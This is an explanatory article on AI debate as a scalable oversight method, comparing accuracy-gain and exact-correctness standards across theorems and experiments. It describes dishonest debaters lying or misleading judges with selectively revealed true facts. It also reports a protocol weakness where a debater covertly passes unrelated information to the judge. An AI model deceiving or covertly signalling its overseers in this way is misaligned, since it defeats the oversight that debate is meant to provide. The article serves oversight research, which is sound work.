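# AI debate and judge accuracy: is the aim to improve on an unaided judge or to reach the correct answer?

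## How AI debate works and two ways to call it successful

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that have more knowledge or reasoning ability than the people in charge of them. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who can be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which of them is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate*, and researchers have since proved theorems about it, tested it with human and machine judges, and used it to train models. Some researchers call debate successful if the judge is right more often than they would have been alone, while others call it successful only if the correct answer wins.

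### Answers that a person cannot check

Training an AI system to do what people want usually requires a person who can tell which of its outputs are good. This is harder for some tasks than others. Irving and colleagues start with tasks that a person can demonstrate, such as picking up a block with a robotic gripper. Other tasks are hard to demonstrate but easy to judge. A person may be unable to make a robot with awkward controls do a backflip, but can still see whether it did one. For harder tasks, the person cannot tell whether a finished answer is right, because the behaviour is too complicated or the flaw too subtle. The person still has to reward or reject the answer, and a system trained on those rewards learns to produce answers that look right to that person.

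One remedy is to have a second AI system point out the flaws, but the person may not be able to judge the criticism either. An alleged flaw can itself be a mistake that someone has to point out, and that correction can be mistaken too. Irving and colleagues proposed letting two systems with opposite interests continue this exchange until it reaches a point small enough for the person to decide. They compared this to the board game Go. A novice who sees a single move by AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, cannot tell whether it is good. But if a second copy of AlphaZero answers the move and the two copies play to the end of the game, the novice only has to count the score.

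Debate belongs to a field called scalable oversight, which looks for ways a weaker overseer can supervise a more capable AI system. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives two definitions of the term. Amodei and colleagues used it in 2016 to mean making good use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues used it in 2022 to mean supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task needs. The later definition is the one that matters for debate, since such an overseer could not check everything even with unlimited time. The same paper reports no documented case of a frontier AI company using methods of this kind in production.

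### The rules of the game

The version of 2018 has five rules:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and picks a winner.
5. One debater's win is the other's loss, and each tries to make its own win as likely as possible.

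The judge follows an instruction in ordinary language, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing. The debaters pick their own answers, so neither has to lie, though most experiments assign one side the wrong answer. Debates are used for training, with the judge's verdict as the reward. After training, the system can stop after rule 2 and answer without a debate.

Irving and colleagues base the method on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a debater who wants to win does best by telling the truth, because a capable opponent will expose anything else. They expected this to hold under optimal play, meaning that neither debater could do better by changing only their own strategy (a Nash equilibrium). As they acknowledge, whether the claim is true for a given judge and a given kind of question is an empirical matter.

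*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), published a few months later, restates the claim loosely, as the assumption that telling the truth is easier for an agent than lying. This compares lying with telling the truth, whereas the original claim compares lying with refuting the lie. A debater can lie easily and still lose if refuting the lie is even easier. The later paper also raises two doubts, unresolved at the time, about whether the assumption holds for statements that are hard to fact-check and whether people can judge accurately when the debaters are better than they are at persuasion and deception.

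Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One debater, Alice, says Alaska, and the other, Bob, says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, which rules Bali out. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. If Alice has nothing further that would change the judge's mind, she resigns and Bali wins. The debate does not stop when the judge feels sure, because this judge might have felt sure of Bali before thinking about passports, and then sure of Alaska after Alice's objection.

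Alice and Bob never discuss the beaches in Bali or the summer weather in Alaska. A full case for either destination would be a large tree of points and replies, and the judge sees only one path through it. One path can be enough because a strong debater would have taken a better line if she had one, so Alice's defeat on passports is evidence that she would also have lost on the weather. For the same reason, she may not change her answer halfway through. If she drops Alaska and says Hawaii, Bob should win, since his answer was good enough to beat the one she gave. This inference depends on the debaters' skill. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, note that debaters who are bad at predicting which lines will win will miss important arguments, which makes the answers worse.

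A game that OpenAI staff played informally, with people as both debaters and the judge, shows how a lie can be refuted. The debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. They can say anything, but each may reveal only one pixel to the judge, which cannot be faked. Suppose Alice says truthfully that a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. Bob, who is arguing for a dog, has to call it something else, so he says it is a blade of grass. Alice replies that grass would show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Each lie commits Bob to further lies about the surroundings, until the two disagree about one pixel and Alice reveals it.

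The honest player usually won. Irving and Askell were wary of concluding much from this, because people are bad at lying. A judge could ruin the game by giving each player fifteen seconds to list details of the picture, which is hard for a person who is making them up. An AI debater might not find this hard.

### The theorem and the digit experiment

The founding paper supports the method with a theorem and an experiment, which measure success differently. The theorem is about correct answers. It shows that for every problem in a very large class, there is a fast judge for whom optimal play by the debaters solves the problem. The vacation question is a small example. Suppose the judge can rank any two destinations without error. If Alice names anything short of the best one, Bob can name a better one and win, so under perfect play she names the best. The judge doesn't have to search through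 every destination to find it. This argument doesn't depend on how well the judge would have chosen unaided, and it has no measure of partial success.

The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that Irving and colleagues had trained to name the digit from six random nonzero pixels, or four in a second version, and then left unchanged. The two debaters, unlike the judge, saw the whole image. At the start, one claimed the true digit and the other a false one. They then took turns revealing one pixel at a time until the judge had six, or four in the second version. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not misreport them. The debater whose digit got the higher score from the judge won.

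These debaters had no training. A search program chose each move by playing out 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, which is about as close to optimal play as is feasible. For each image, the liar tried all nine false digits and won if any of them fooled the judge.

| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Honest debater wins, liar names a digit first | Honest debater wins, liar names no digit |
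|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The main result is that accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The baseline is the same network, given the same number of randomly picked pixels and choosing among all ten digits. The baseline judge therefore has poor evidence, and the experiment doesn't show how well the network would have done with pixels picked by a single helpful adviser.

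Much of the gain also comes from making the liar commit to an answer. In the last column, the liar names no digit and wins if the judge picks any wrong one, so it can switch digits as the pixels are revealed. Without commitment, the gain falls from 29.5 to 15.0 percentage points with six pixels, and from 37.0 to 11.5 with four. Irving and colleagues consider the version with commitment the truer model of debate, since both sides in a debate state their answers first, and that seems fair. But the size of the gain then depends on the rules as much as on the arguing.

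A later forum post, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, casts some doubt on why the judge improved. Its version divides each image into 36 cells, shows the judge four of them, and measures how often the debater who goes first commits to the true class. With a judge trained only on random cells, debate barely did better than pooling that judge's verdicts over many random selections, at most 2.9% better across six sets of images. The post concludes that an opponent mainly stops a debater from exploiting the judge's weaknesses. The setup differs from the original in several ways, but its findings are a reason not to treat the digit result as evidence for the reasoning behind the theorem.

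The 88.9% is both the judge's accuracy after debate, compared with 59.4% unaided, and the share of images on which honesty was the winning strategy, compared with an ideal of 100%. The announcement of the paper, OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), combines the two, reporting that the honest player wins 88.9% of the time, "in the process boosting the judge above its unaided accuracy". Later researchers have mostly used the comparison with the unaided judge. For example, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) describes the experiment as one in which debaters help a limited judge to classify images more accurately.

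Debate fell short of 100% accuracy, with the liar winning on 11.1% of the images. The search came close to optimal play, so poor play is unlikely to explain these losses. Most of the successful lies passed off another digit as an 8 or a 9, such as a 5 as an 8, probably because the rules allowed only nonzero pixels and the honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have had ink. The 88.9% average does not show this weakness, which a better rule might fix.

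### Accuracy gain and exact correctness

Under the accuracy gain standard, debate succeeds if the judge is more accurate after it than a stated baseline. The default baseline is the unaided judge, meaning the same judge answering the same questions without a debate. Under the exact correctness standard, debate succeeds only if the correct answer wins for every question in a stated class, given stated assumptions such as optimal play and a judge who makes no mistakes on the final small point.

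Suppose a judge answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 50 right, the score expected from guessing. After debates on the same questions, the judge gets 70 right. Measured by accuracy gain, debate is a clear success, with an improvement of 20 percentage points. It still fails the test of exact correctness because the wrong answer won 30 debates, and even one such loss would be enough to fail. If the judge already knew all 100 answers and the right side won every debate, exact correctness would hold on those questions but the accuracy gain would be zero. To avoid that case, Irving and Askell ask experimenters to use questions where the false answer is plausible and the judge does not know the true one beforehand.

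Their essay uses both standards without choosing between them. They wanted experiments to find out which form of debate is "most truth-seeking", but set no level that a debate had to reach. When they explain what debate offers over direct questioning, they compare it with the judge alone, saying it could yield correct answers that the judge would not have reached without help. In the tests they describe, however, debate succeeds if the winning argument states an answer the experimenters already know to be correct, and the question to settle is whether the winning strategy is honest.

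As a fallback, Irving and Askell suggest showing that one debate format is reliably better than another, since that finding might carry over to more advanced systems even if a finding that a format is truth-seeking does not. This would be weaker than showing an accuracy gain over an unaided judge, because one format could beat another while both leave the judge worse off than no debate. They take that danger seriously because they expect debate to magnify whatever the judge brings to it, so a judge who welcomes statements that flatter a bias could become more biased.

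Papers from 2026 use both standards. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked people about little-known developments in science and technology before and after they read a debate between two AI models. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, and they count this as support for debate as a form of human oversight, though more than two in five of the final answers were wrong. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) works with a guarantee that the debater who proposes an answer has a winning strategy if and only if the answer is correct. An accuracy of 57.6% falls far short of that standard, but it does not refute the guarantee, which concerns what the best strategy can achieve before a judge who applies the rules of the proof, because the people in the experiment were not such judges.

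## What the theorems mean by a correct answer

The theorems about debate come from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time or memory needed to solve them. In this field, a problem is a family of yes-or-no questions, such as "are there exactly k primes up to x?" for every k and x. Each question has one right answer. A method solves the problem only if it answers every question correctly, and exact correctness means applying this standard to debate.

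### From answering alone to judging a debate

Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a fast algorithm, H. "Fast" means that H runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The length is the number of symbols needed to write the question down, so a question about a 200-digit number is short even though the number is enormous. The debaters can use unlimited computation.

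The problems that such a judge can solve alone form the class P. Testing whether a number is prime is one of them.

Checking an answer can be much easier than finding one. Suppose someone asks whether 8,051 has a factor between 2 and 90. An adviser offers 83, and the judge only has to confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every correct "yes" has a short proof that the judge can check, and a wrong "yes" has none.

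Testing a claim that covers every alternative, such as the claim in the vacation debate that no destination is better, takes a second adviser who argues against the first. The answer is "yes" if Alice can make a move after which the judge sides with her whatever Bob replies. With each added move, the class of problems that debate can solve grows or stays the same. If the number of moves may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the class is PSPACE, which contains every problem that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Examples are perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

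The table shows this in symbols, where q is the question, ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for all". The last column lists the training methods that Irving and colleagues match to each class.

| What the judge hears | The answer is "yes" if | Class | Matching training method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | H(q) = 1 | P | Supervised learning, from labelled answers |
| One proposed proof | ∃x H(q, x) = 1 | NP | Reinforcement learning, from judged answers |
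| A move and a reply | ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1 | Σ₂P | Two-round games |
| A long exchange | ∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1 | PSPACE | Games with a variable number of rounds |

### The theorem of 2018

The theorem is that for any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that optimal play in a debate with polynomially many moves solves it. The short proof uses a textbook result that any PSPACE problem can be written as a formula like the one in the table's last row. If each ∃ is Alice's turn and each ∀ is Bob's, the formula describes a debate, and it is true exactly when Alice can win whatever Bob does.

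The textbook result uses repeated halving. Suppose Alice claims that a computer, starting from a certain state, will be in some other state about a million steps later. She must also say what state it is in halfway. If her overall claim is false, she must be wrong about the first half or the second, and Bob picks a half where she is wrong. She then gives the state at the midpoint of that half, and the process repeats. After 20 halvings, they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check.

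The theorems guarantee that Alice has a strategy that beats anything Bob does if the true answer is "yes" (completeness), and that Bob has a strategy that beats anything Alice does if it is "no" (soundness). When the judge uses randomness, the guarantee may allow a small probability of error. In *Constant-Coin Complete-Information Debates for P with Arbitrarily Small Strong Error*, Gezer (2026) shows that a judge with a fixed amount of memory and a fixed number of coin tosses is enough for every problem in P. Alice can win with certainty if the answer is "yes", and Bob can win with probability arbitrarily close to 1 if it is "no". Gezer also counts a debate that never ends as an error, so a debater defending the wrong answer gains nothing by stalling.

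The unaided judge is relevant only when comparing the two classes, since H can solve the problems in P without a debate and those in PSPACE with one. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is larger than P, but nobody has proved it. If the classes were equal, the theorem would still be true, but H could solve the same problems without a debate.

### Counting the primes up to 16

Irving and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a debate about how many primes there are up to some number. The six primes up to 16 are 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13. Suppose Alice claims there are seven. In each round she splits her total between the two halves of the range, and Bob names a half where her number is wrong.

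| Round | Range | Alice's claim | Her split | True split | Bob names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–16 | 7 | 4 in 1–8, 3 in 9–16 | 4 and 2 | 9–16 |
| 2 | 9–16 | 3 | 1 in 9–12, 2 in 13–16 | 1 and 1 | 13–16 |
| 3 | 13–16 | 2 | 1 in 13–14, 1 in 15–16 | 1 and 0 | 15–16 |
| 4 | 15–16 | 1 | 1 at 15, 0 at 16 | 0 and 0 | 15 |

After four rounds, the debate has narrowed from Alice's claim that there are seven primes to her claim that 15 is prime. The judge finds that 15 = 3 × 5, so Alice loses.

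Putting the extra prime somewhere else wouldn't have helped her. Her two numbers have to add up to seven and the true ones add up to six, so at least one of hers is always wrong. If she says six and divides it honestly, Bob has no false half to name, and the judge's test will confirm her claim about whichever number they end on. So her best strategy is to tell the truth from the start.

With a range this small, the judge could test all 16 numbers. But each doubling of the range doubles the number of tests and adds only one round to the debate. For the primes up to 2²⁰⁰, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite takes roughly 2¹⁰⁰ steps, or about 40 trillion years at a billion steps a second. The debate takes 200 rounds, and the judge does a little arithmetic in each round and tests one number at the end. A judge limited to polynomial time cannot do the count alone by any known method,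 because the work grows exponentially with the length of the question, which is about 200 binary digits here.

The debaters still have to count the primes. Alice needs the true number in each range, and Bob needs to know which of her numbers is false. The theorem leaves out this difficulty by assuming that both have unlimited computing power.

### What the theorem assumes

The first premise is optimal play, though only the debater with the correct answer has to play well, since a winning strategy beats every opponent. Even a small weakness can make that debater lose. In the example above, if Bob knows that Alice's total is wrong but has to guess which half is false in each round, he has a one in sixteen chance of reaching 15, and he would have almost no chance in a debate of 200 rounds.

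Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that debaters who come close will still try to be honest, but say this hope is "far from a solid argument". They also say training might go wrong if both debaters learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any. One of them could then start lying again and win for a while.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* raises a related objection, that training may never find a winning strategy even if one exists. The paper treats debaters as learners who don't know the judge's rules and see only verdicts. It describes cases where two opposed debaters can never learn the right answers, but two cooperating ones could after a limited number of mistakes. It also argues that AI systems are unlikely to solve the hardest PSPACE problems. When a system like AlphaFold, which predicts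 the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general, it has probably learned regularities in the cases that occur in nature. If so, an AI system's advantage over people may come mostly from what it has learned, whereas the theorem is about computing power.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally able models, one of them truthful, and that this may not be realistic. In the 2018 theorem, truthfulness results from optimal play and is not a separate assumption. The objection still applies in practice, because two copies of one model may share a false belief, and then neither will argue against it.

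The second premise is that the judge never errs on the last small step. In the theorem, the judge H is an algorithm chosen to suit the problem, but a real debate has to use the people or models available. Irving and colleagues think debate works once judges are good enough, but they don't know whether people are. They imagine a debate about a mathematical proof thousands of pages long, with the debate ending at a step like this: free functors are left adjoints of forgetful functors, forgetful functors are unique, left adjoints are unique, so free functors are unique. A person who has never heard these terms might still see that the conclusion follows. Experiments are needed to find out whether people can do this reliably, without a debater slipping a flaw past them.

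The judge must also be able to check the facts that the last step depends on. In the prime-counting debate, the judge can test any number. But if one debater says a coin landed heads and the other says tails, debate is useless unless the judge can see the coin.

Finally, the question must have a determinate answer. Whether a number is prime has one, but which vacation is best depends on what the traveller wants. Irving and colleagues worry about questions where people can't state their criteria, or have to weigh several kinds of evidence that can't simply be added together.

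No real debate meets the first premise, and few if any meet the second, since people and language models both make mistakes. Whether a debate meets the other two depends on its subject. A debate about arithmetic, or about a text that both sides can quote, may meet both, while one about whether a new policy will be good for a country may meet neither.

Irving and colleagues call their complexity arguments "analogies only" and don't expect practical machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. They take the theorem to show that weak supervision need not limit an AI system, at least in theory. The theorem is not evidence that people can judge debates well.

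### An honest debater with limited computation

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) drops the first theorem's assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. The honest debater needs only polynomial time and the judge does far less work than that, though the dishonest debater may still have unlimited time. The paper's example is a language model that drafts a long legal contract. Every passage matters because one misplaced comma can cost millions, but having experts read each draft closely just to produce one training label would be too expensive.

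The theorems also change what "correct" means. They treat human judgement as an oracle, a black box that takes a question and returns an answer. A correct answer is the one that a fixed procedure would reach by consulting this oracle as often as it needs to. The theorems therefore guarantee that a debate with little human input agrees with a very long and careful human review. If that review would reach a wrong answer, the debate can reach the same wrong answer and still count as correct.

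The oracle is also the reason for having two debaters. Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a fast judge can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a single untrusted prover. That result requires an exact mathematical description of the computation, and it fails when some steps consult a black box such as the oracle. Chen and colleagues explain that the theorem about debate still holds in that case, so adding a second debater lets the judge verify these computations too. They show that a single prover can be enough if a small share of wrong answers from the oracle wouldn't change the conclusion, but other researchers have proved that this can't work for every computation.

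The simplest protocol has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of her computation, including each answer she expects the oracle to give.
2. Bob names one step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step, asking a human at most one question.

Every step will pass if Alice is right, but if she is wrong, Bob can find a faulty step by doing the computation himself. The judge needs the same number of human answers for ten steps as for ten million. In a version for search problems, Alice first proposes a solution or plan and then defends it in the same way.

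People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat the case where the oracle's answers are random. The original proposal had a gap here, because when a simulation includes chance, a dishonest Alice can pick outcomes that each look plausible but are extremely unlikely together. In the new protocol, Alice states a probability for each step, and the two debaters draw the outcome together so that neither controls it.

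Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and says there is a 3/4 chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters, and Alice wins if the share who find a clear flaw is close enough to 3/4.

For this to work, small changes in human opinion must not change the conclusion much. Specifically, if no probability in the oracle's answers changes by more than some amount, the probability of the final result must change by less than K times that amount. The number of human answers grows with K² but not with the length of the computation, so it is constant if K is fixed. Even with K = 1, the protocol as written calls for about 20 million answers to settle one objection (192 × 150² × ln 100). A proof of this kind doesn't need to keep its constants low, but a practical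 version would have to use far fewer answers.

With random answers, the correct side wins with a probability of at least 3/5. This holds for every question in the class and against every opponent, so a majority vote over 151 independent debates is right more than 99% of the time. The 57.6% accuracy that Carro and colleagues measured in people is close to 3/5, but it is an average over questions, not a minimum for each one. If readers tend to pick the wrong side on some of those questions, a larger vote makes the wrong result more likely on them.

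In Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol, human raters answer the judge's questions during training, while the debaters rely on what they have already learned about human judgement. After training, the system still runs a debate each time someone uses it, but without human raters, and the user relies on Alice's answer unless Bob objects. In the original proposal, the trained system could answer without a debate.

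The guarantee from Brown-Cohen and colleagues covers fewer problems than the 2018 theorem. It applies only where a person could in principle have checked the whole argument step by step, which rules out counting the primes up to 2²⁰⁰ by any known method. It also assumes debaters can predict human answers very accurately, which they suspect may overestimate AI systems. Giving both debaters unlimited computing power would extend the guarantee to the larger class of problems again, but it would hide the problem of obfuscated arguments, whose flaws an honest debater with realistic limits cannot find. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, have since extended exact guarantees for debaters with limited computation to arguments whose conclusions don't depend on a few sub-claims.

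Exact correctness covers only the verdict, so a protocol that always gives the correct one may still let a debater influence the judge in other ways. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show this for the protocol with random answers. Since the judge can only estimate probabilities from samples, Alice can alter her numbers slightly without losing, and so give the judge information about something unrelated to the question. Each round may convey very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. An extra check for persistent deviations reduces the problem without removing it.

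### How little of a debate the judge has to read

Human time is scarce, so it matters how much of a debate the judge has to inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measure this with debate query complexity, the smallest total number of bits from the question and transcript that a judge must inspect so that the honest debater can always force the right verdict. The transcript can be any length, and both debaters again have unlimited computing power.

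The first case is a computation carried out by a circuit, a network of simple gates that each combine two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate. Bob either accepts her work or names a gate where she made a mistake. The judge reads that gate's number, then its output and two inputs from Alice's list, which are one bit each. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads at most log₂ s + 3 bits. For a circuit with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) gates, that is at most 23 bits.

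The same method works on the judge's own reasoning. After an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the computation the judge would do to reach a verdict, and Bob looks for a mistake in it. The judge then checks one step instead of reading the debate. This gives the main theorem, that for questions of length n, a judge who inspects a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly. That class is PSPACE plus a hint of polynomial length that may differ for each question length.

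The judge cannot do much better than this. If the answer can depend on any of the n bits in the question, the judge must be able to reach all of them. Each bit the judge reads can lead to one of two next bits, so fewer than 2^ℓ bits are within reach in ℓ inspections. The judge therefore needs at least log₂ n inspections. Choosing at random what to read saves at most about three inspections.

According to the paper, a judge needs around 20 inspections for a question of a million bits, however complex the problem. But 20, which is about log₂ 1,000,000, is the minimum for a problem that depends on every bit. The upper limit depends on the size of the circuit that does the judge's work, and is 43 if the circuit has n² gates for an n-bit question. The number of inspections therefore depends on the problem, though even 43 cover only a tiny part of the debate.

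The judge can ignore the rest of the transcript only because Bob has checked it. If Bob misses the one faulty gate out of a million and names a sound one, the judge will find no error and Alice's wrong answer will win. The theorem rules out this case by assuming that the debaters have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge would still have so little to check if the debaters had limited computation, and whether debates between real language models follow the same pattern.

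## Correct within a margin: worst case and average case

The theorems from complexity theory concern yes-or-no questions, so a verdict is either right or wrong. Answers to other questions can be nearly right. An estimate of the distance to the Moon may be off by a kilometre or by half the distance, and the second-best restaurant in town may be nearly as good as the best. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, built a model that covers such questions. They measure how far the winning answer is from the true one and work out when that distance stays small.

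### Debate error

The model has a set of possible worlds, each with a probability. One of them, w, is drawn at random, and both debaters see it. They choose their answers to a question q at the same time, then take turns arguing. The judge can then run one check on the facts, such as looking up a claim, before dividing the reward between them. The answer with the larger reward is the outcome of the debate.

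Kovařík and Carey write τ(q, a, w) for the distance between an answer a and the truth in world w. It is zero for a correct answer and larger for worse ones. For the question about restaurants, it could be how dissatisfied the diner would be. The debate error is the distance between the outcome and the truth. A debate is truth-promoting within ε in world w if, for every pair of optimal strategies,

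supₜ τ(q, o(t, w), w) ≤ ε.

Here t is a debate that those strategies could produce in world w, o(t, w) is the winning answer, and supₜ gives the largest error among all such debates. If the inequality holds in every possible world, the debate is truth-promoting within ε in the worst case.

The average version tolerates large errors if they are rare enough. For every pair σ of optimal strategies, it requires that

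E(w∼π) E(t∼σ) τ(q, o(t, w), w) ≤ ε.

The inner E averages over the debates that σ can produce in a given world, and the outer E averages over the worlds, weighted by their probabilities under π.

With ε = 0, the worst-case version requires exact correctness. On a yes-or-no question the error is either 0 or 1, so any worst-case margin below 1 also requires exact correctness. The average error on such questions is the share of wrong verdicts, so an average error of 0.3 means 70% accuracy.

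Neither version refers to the unaided judge. Kovařík and Carey describe debate as a way to amplify a judge's capabilities, but a debate can meet their definition for some ε above zero and still leave the judge no better off. Leaving out the comparison with an unaided judge makes sense for someone who starts with no firm opinion and plans to act on whichever answer wins, but someone who already has an opinion and wants to know whether the debate improved it needs that comparison too.

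### Debates that reveal one fact at a time

To get concrete results, Kovařík and Carey study a toy version of debate called feature debate. A world is a list of facts, each a number between 0 and 1. The answer to the question depends on those facts and is also a number between 0 and 1. Each of the two debaters reveals one fact per round, so N rounds reveal 2N facts. The 2018 digit experiment, in which the facts were pixels, inspired this setup.

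Debaters in a feature debate never lie. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out because the opponent could point to a false statement and the judge could check it, so lying would not help the debater. Any error in the judge's conclusion must therefore result from true statements.

The judge starts with the right probability for every world. After the debate, the judge's belief is the average of the true answers across all the worlds that fit the revealed facts. A debater does well if the answer they named is closer to that final belief than their opponent's answer is, so one debater tries to push the belief up and the other down. Whoever speaks last has an advantage, so the final belief may depend on who started. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those between the two beliefs that the two speaking orders would produce. The worst debate error in a given world is the distance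 from the truth to the further of those two beliefs.

Their main positive result is that N rounds are enough if the answer depends on at most N facts. Each debater has N turns, so either can reveal every relevant fact alone. The judge then knows the answer whatever the other debater does. Both debaters can foresee this, so they both name the true answer at the start.

The guarantee no longer holds if the answer depends on N + 1 facts. The debate error can then be 1, the maximum, in the worst world, and for some questions the average error is 1/2.

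### Three small examples

Kovařík and Carey describe three kinds of question on which feature debate does badly. The small examples below illustrate each kind. Their numbers follow from the model but do not appear in the paper.

In one example, a two-round debate is about whether three facts are all true. Each fact is true with probability 1/2, independently of the others, so the unaided judge believes that all three are true with probability 1/8. Alice argues for yes and Bob for no. If any fact is false, Bob reveals it and the judge's belief drops to 0, which is correct. If all three are true, Alice reveals two of them, while Bob uses his turns on irrelevant facts. The judge still gives the third fact a probability of 1/2, so the judge's belief that all three are true ends at 1/2.

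The true answer in that case is 1, so the debate has reduced the error from 7/8 to 1/2 without making the judge right. Averaged over all the worlds, the unaided judge's error is

(1/8 × 7/8) + (7/8 × 1/8) = 7/32.

After the debate, the judge errs only in the world where all three facts are true, so the average error is 1/8 × 1/2 = 1/16. The debate makes the judge much more accurate, but the judge is still not exactly correct in that world. Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because Alice needs three facts to prove her side and Bob needs only one.

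**Is the number of true facts odd?** Again there are three fair-coin facts and two rounds. Until the judge knows all three facts, the number is as likely to be odd as even, so the judge's belief stays at 1/2. Alice and Bob get two turns each, which is enough to reveal all three facts, but the debater who would lose if the last fact were revealed does not reveal it. The judge's error is therefore 1/2 both before and after the debate, in every world.

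The judge at least knows that the question is still open. This changes if true facts are rare. Suppose each of the three facts has a 1% chance of being true, and all three are true. The judge first thinks it 3% likely that the number of true facts is odd. That belief rises to 98% after the first fact is revealed, falls to 1% after the second, and would reach 100% after the third. The judge is confident throughout but keeps changing sides. If the judge's starting beliefs are correct, this happens in one in a million worlds, but Kovařík and Carey warn that a biased judge might see it much more often.

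The judge must decide whether a plan is sound, which it is unless it has a problem with no fix. There are two possible problems, each with its own possible fix. In the model, a problem or fix exists only if a number drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 is exactly 1. The unaided judge therefore gives each of them probability zero and is certain that the plan is sound.

Suppose both problems and both fixes exist, so the plan is sound and the judge is initially right. In a one-round debate, Alice defends the plan and speaks first. She can reveal one of the fixes in advance, but Bob then reveals the other problem. The judge considers a fix for it practically impossible and ends up certain that the plan is unsound, even though everything Bob said was true. If Bob had spoken first, Alice could have answered whichever problem he raised, so swapping the speaking order reverses the verdict.

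| Question | Judge's belief in "yes", unaided | Belief after debate | Truth | Average error, unaided | Average error after debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are all three facts true? (all are) | 1/8 | 1/2 | 1 | 7/32 | 1/16 |
| Is the number of true facts odd? (all three are true) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Is the plan sound? (two problems, two fixes) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The average errors for the plan are zero because a world with even one of these problems has probability zero, but the debate still has the worst possible error in a single case. The same thing happens with less extreme numbers. If a judge gives each problem and each fix a probability of 1%, the judge's belief that the plan is sound falls from 98% to 1%.

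These failures depend partly on the toy game, in which debaters can reveal facts but can't make claims about them. If Alice could say "all three facts are true" and Bob had to name a false one, the judge would need to check only one fact, and the unfair question would be easy. Repeated halving would settle the odd-number question, as in the prime-counting debate. A rule in the 2018 proposal by Irving and colleagues might also have discouraged Bob's tactic against the plan. It lets a debater win by exposing a flaw in just one of the opponent's arguments, so raising many weak objections is risky. The rule only helps if the honest debater gets a turn to reply, though, and some questions may not break down into smaller ones. Kovařík and Carey consider high-level claims an especially promising addition to their model, and present the hard questions as simple versions of problems that real debates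 may have.

### When one standard implies the other

A debate with zero error in every world is at least as accurate as any unaided judge, and more accurate than one who is sometimes wrong. No other guarantee about correct answers settles the comparison without information about the judge.

A worst-case margin above zero does not show whether debate improves on the unaided judge. If a debate is truth-promoting within 0.1 and the judge's own estimates are always within 0.05, the debate may double the judge's error. Similarly, an average error of ε is an improvement only if ε is smaller than the unaided judge's average error. In the example with three facts, debate is an improvement because its average error is 1/16 and the unaided judge's is 7/32. An average error of 1/16 would be worse than no debate for a judge whose unaided average error was 1/20.

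An accuracy gain implies nothing about any single case. The judge in the earlier example, who went from 50 right answers out of 100 to 70, may have corrected 20 mistakes and made no new ones, or corrected all 50 mistakes and made 30 new ones.

A low average error limits how common large errors can be. If the average error is ε, the probability of an error of size s or more is at most ε/s, because more frequent errors of that size would push the average above ε. With an average of 1/16, an error of 1/2 or more can occur at most one time in eight. The debate about three facts reaches that limit exactly. But the limit doesn't identify the cases with large errors, so a user can't tell from it whether the debate at hand is one of them.

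### A judge who ignores how debaters choose their evidence

Some questions suit feature debate better, such as those where each fact can change the answer at most half as much as the one before. Kovařík and Carey study this case in a version where each argument reveals one binary digit of a fact. If the true answer can vary by at most L, they bound the error after 100 rounds at L/1,024.

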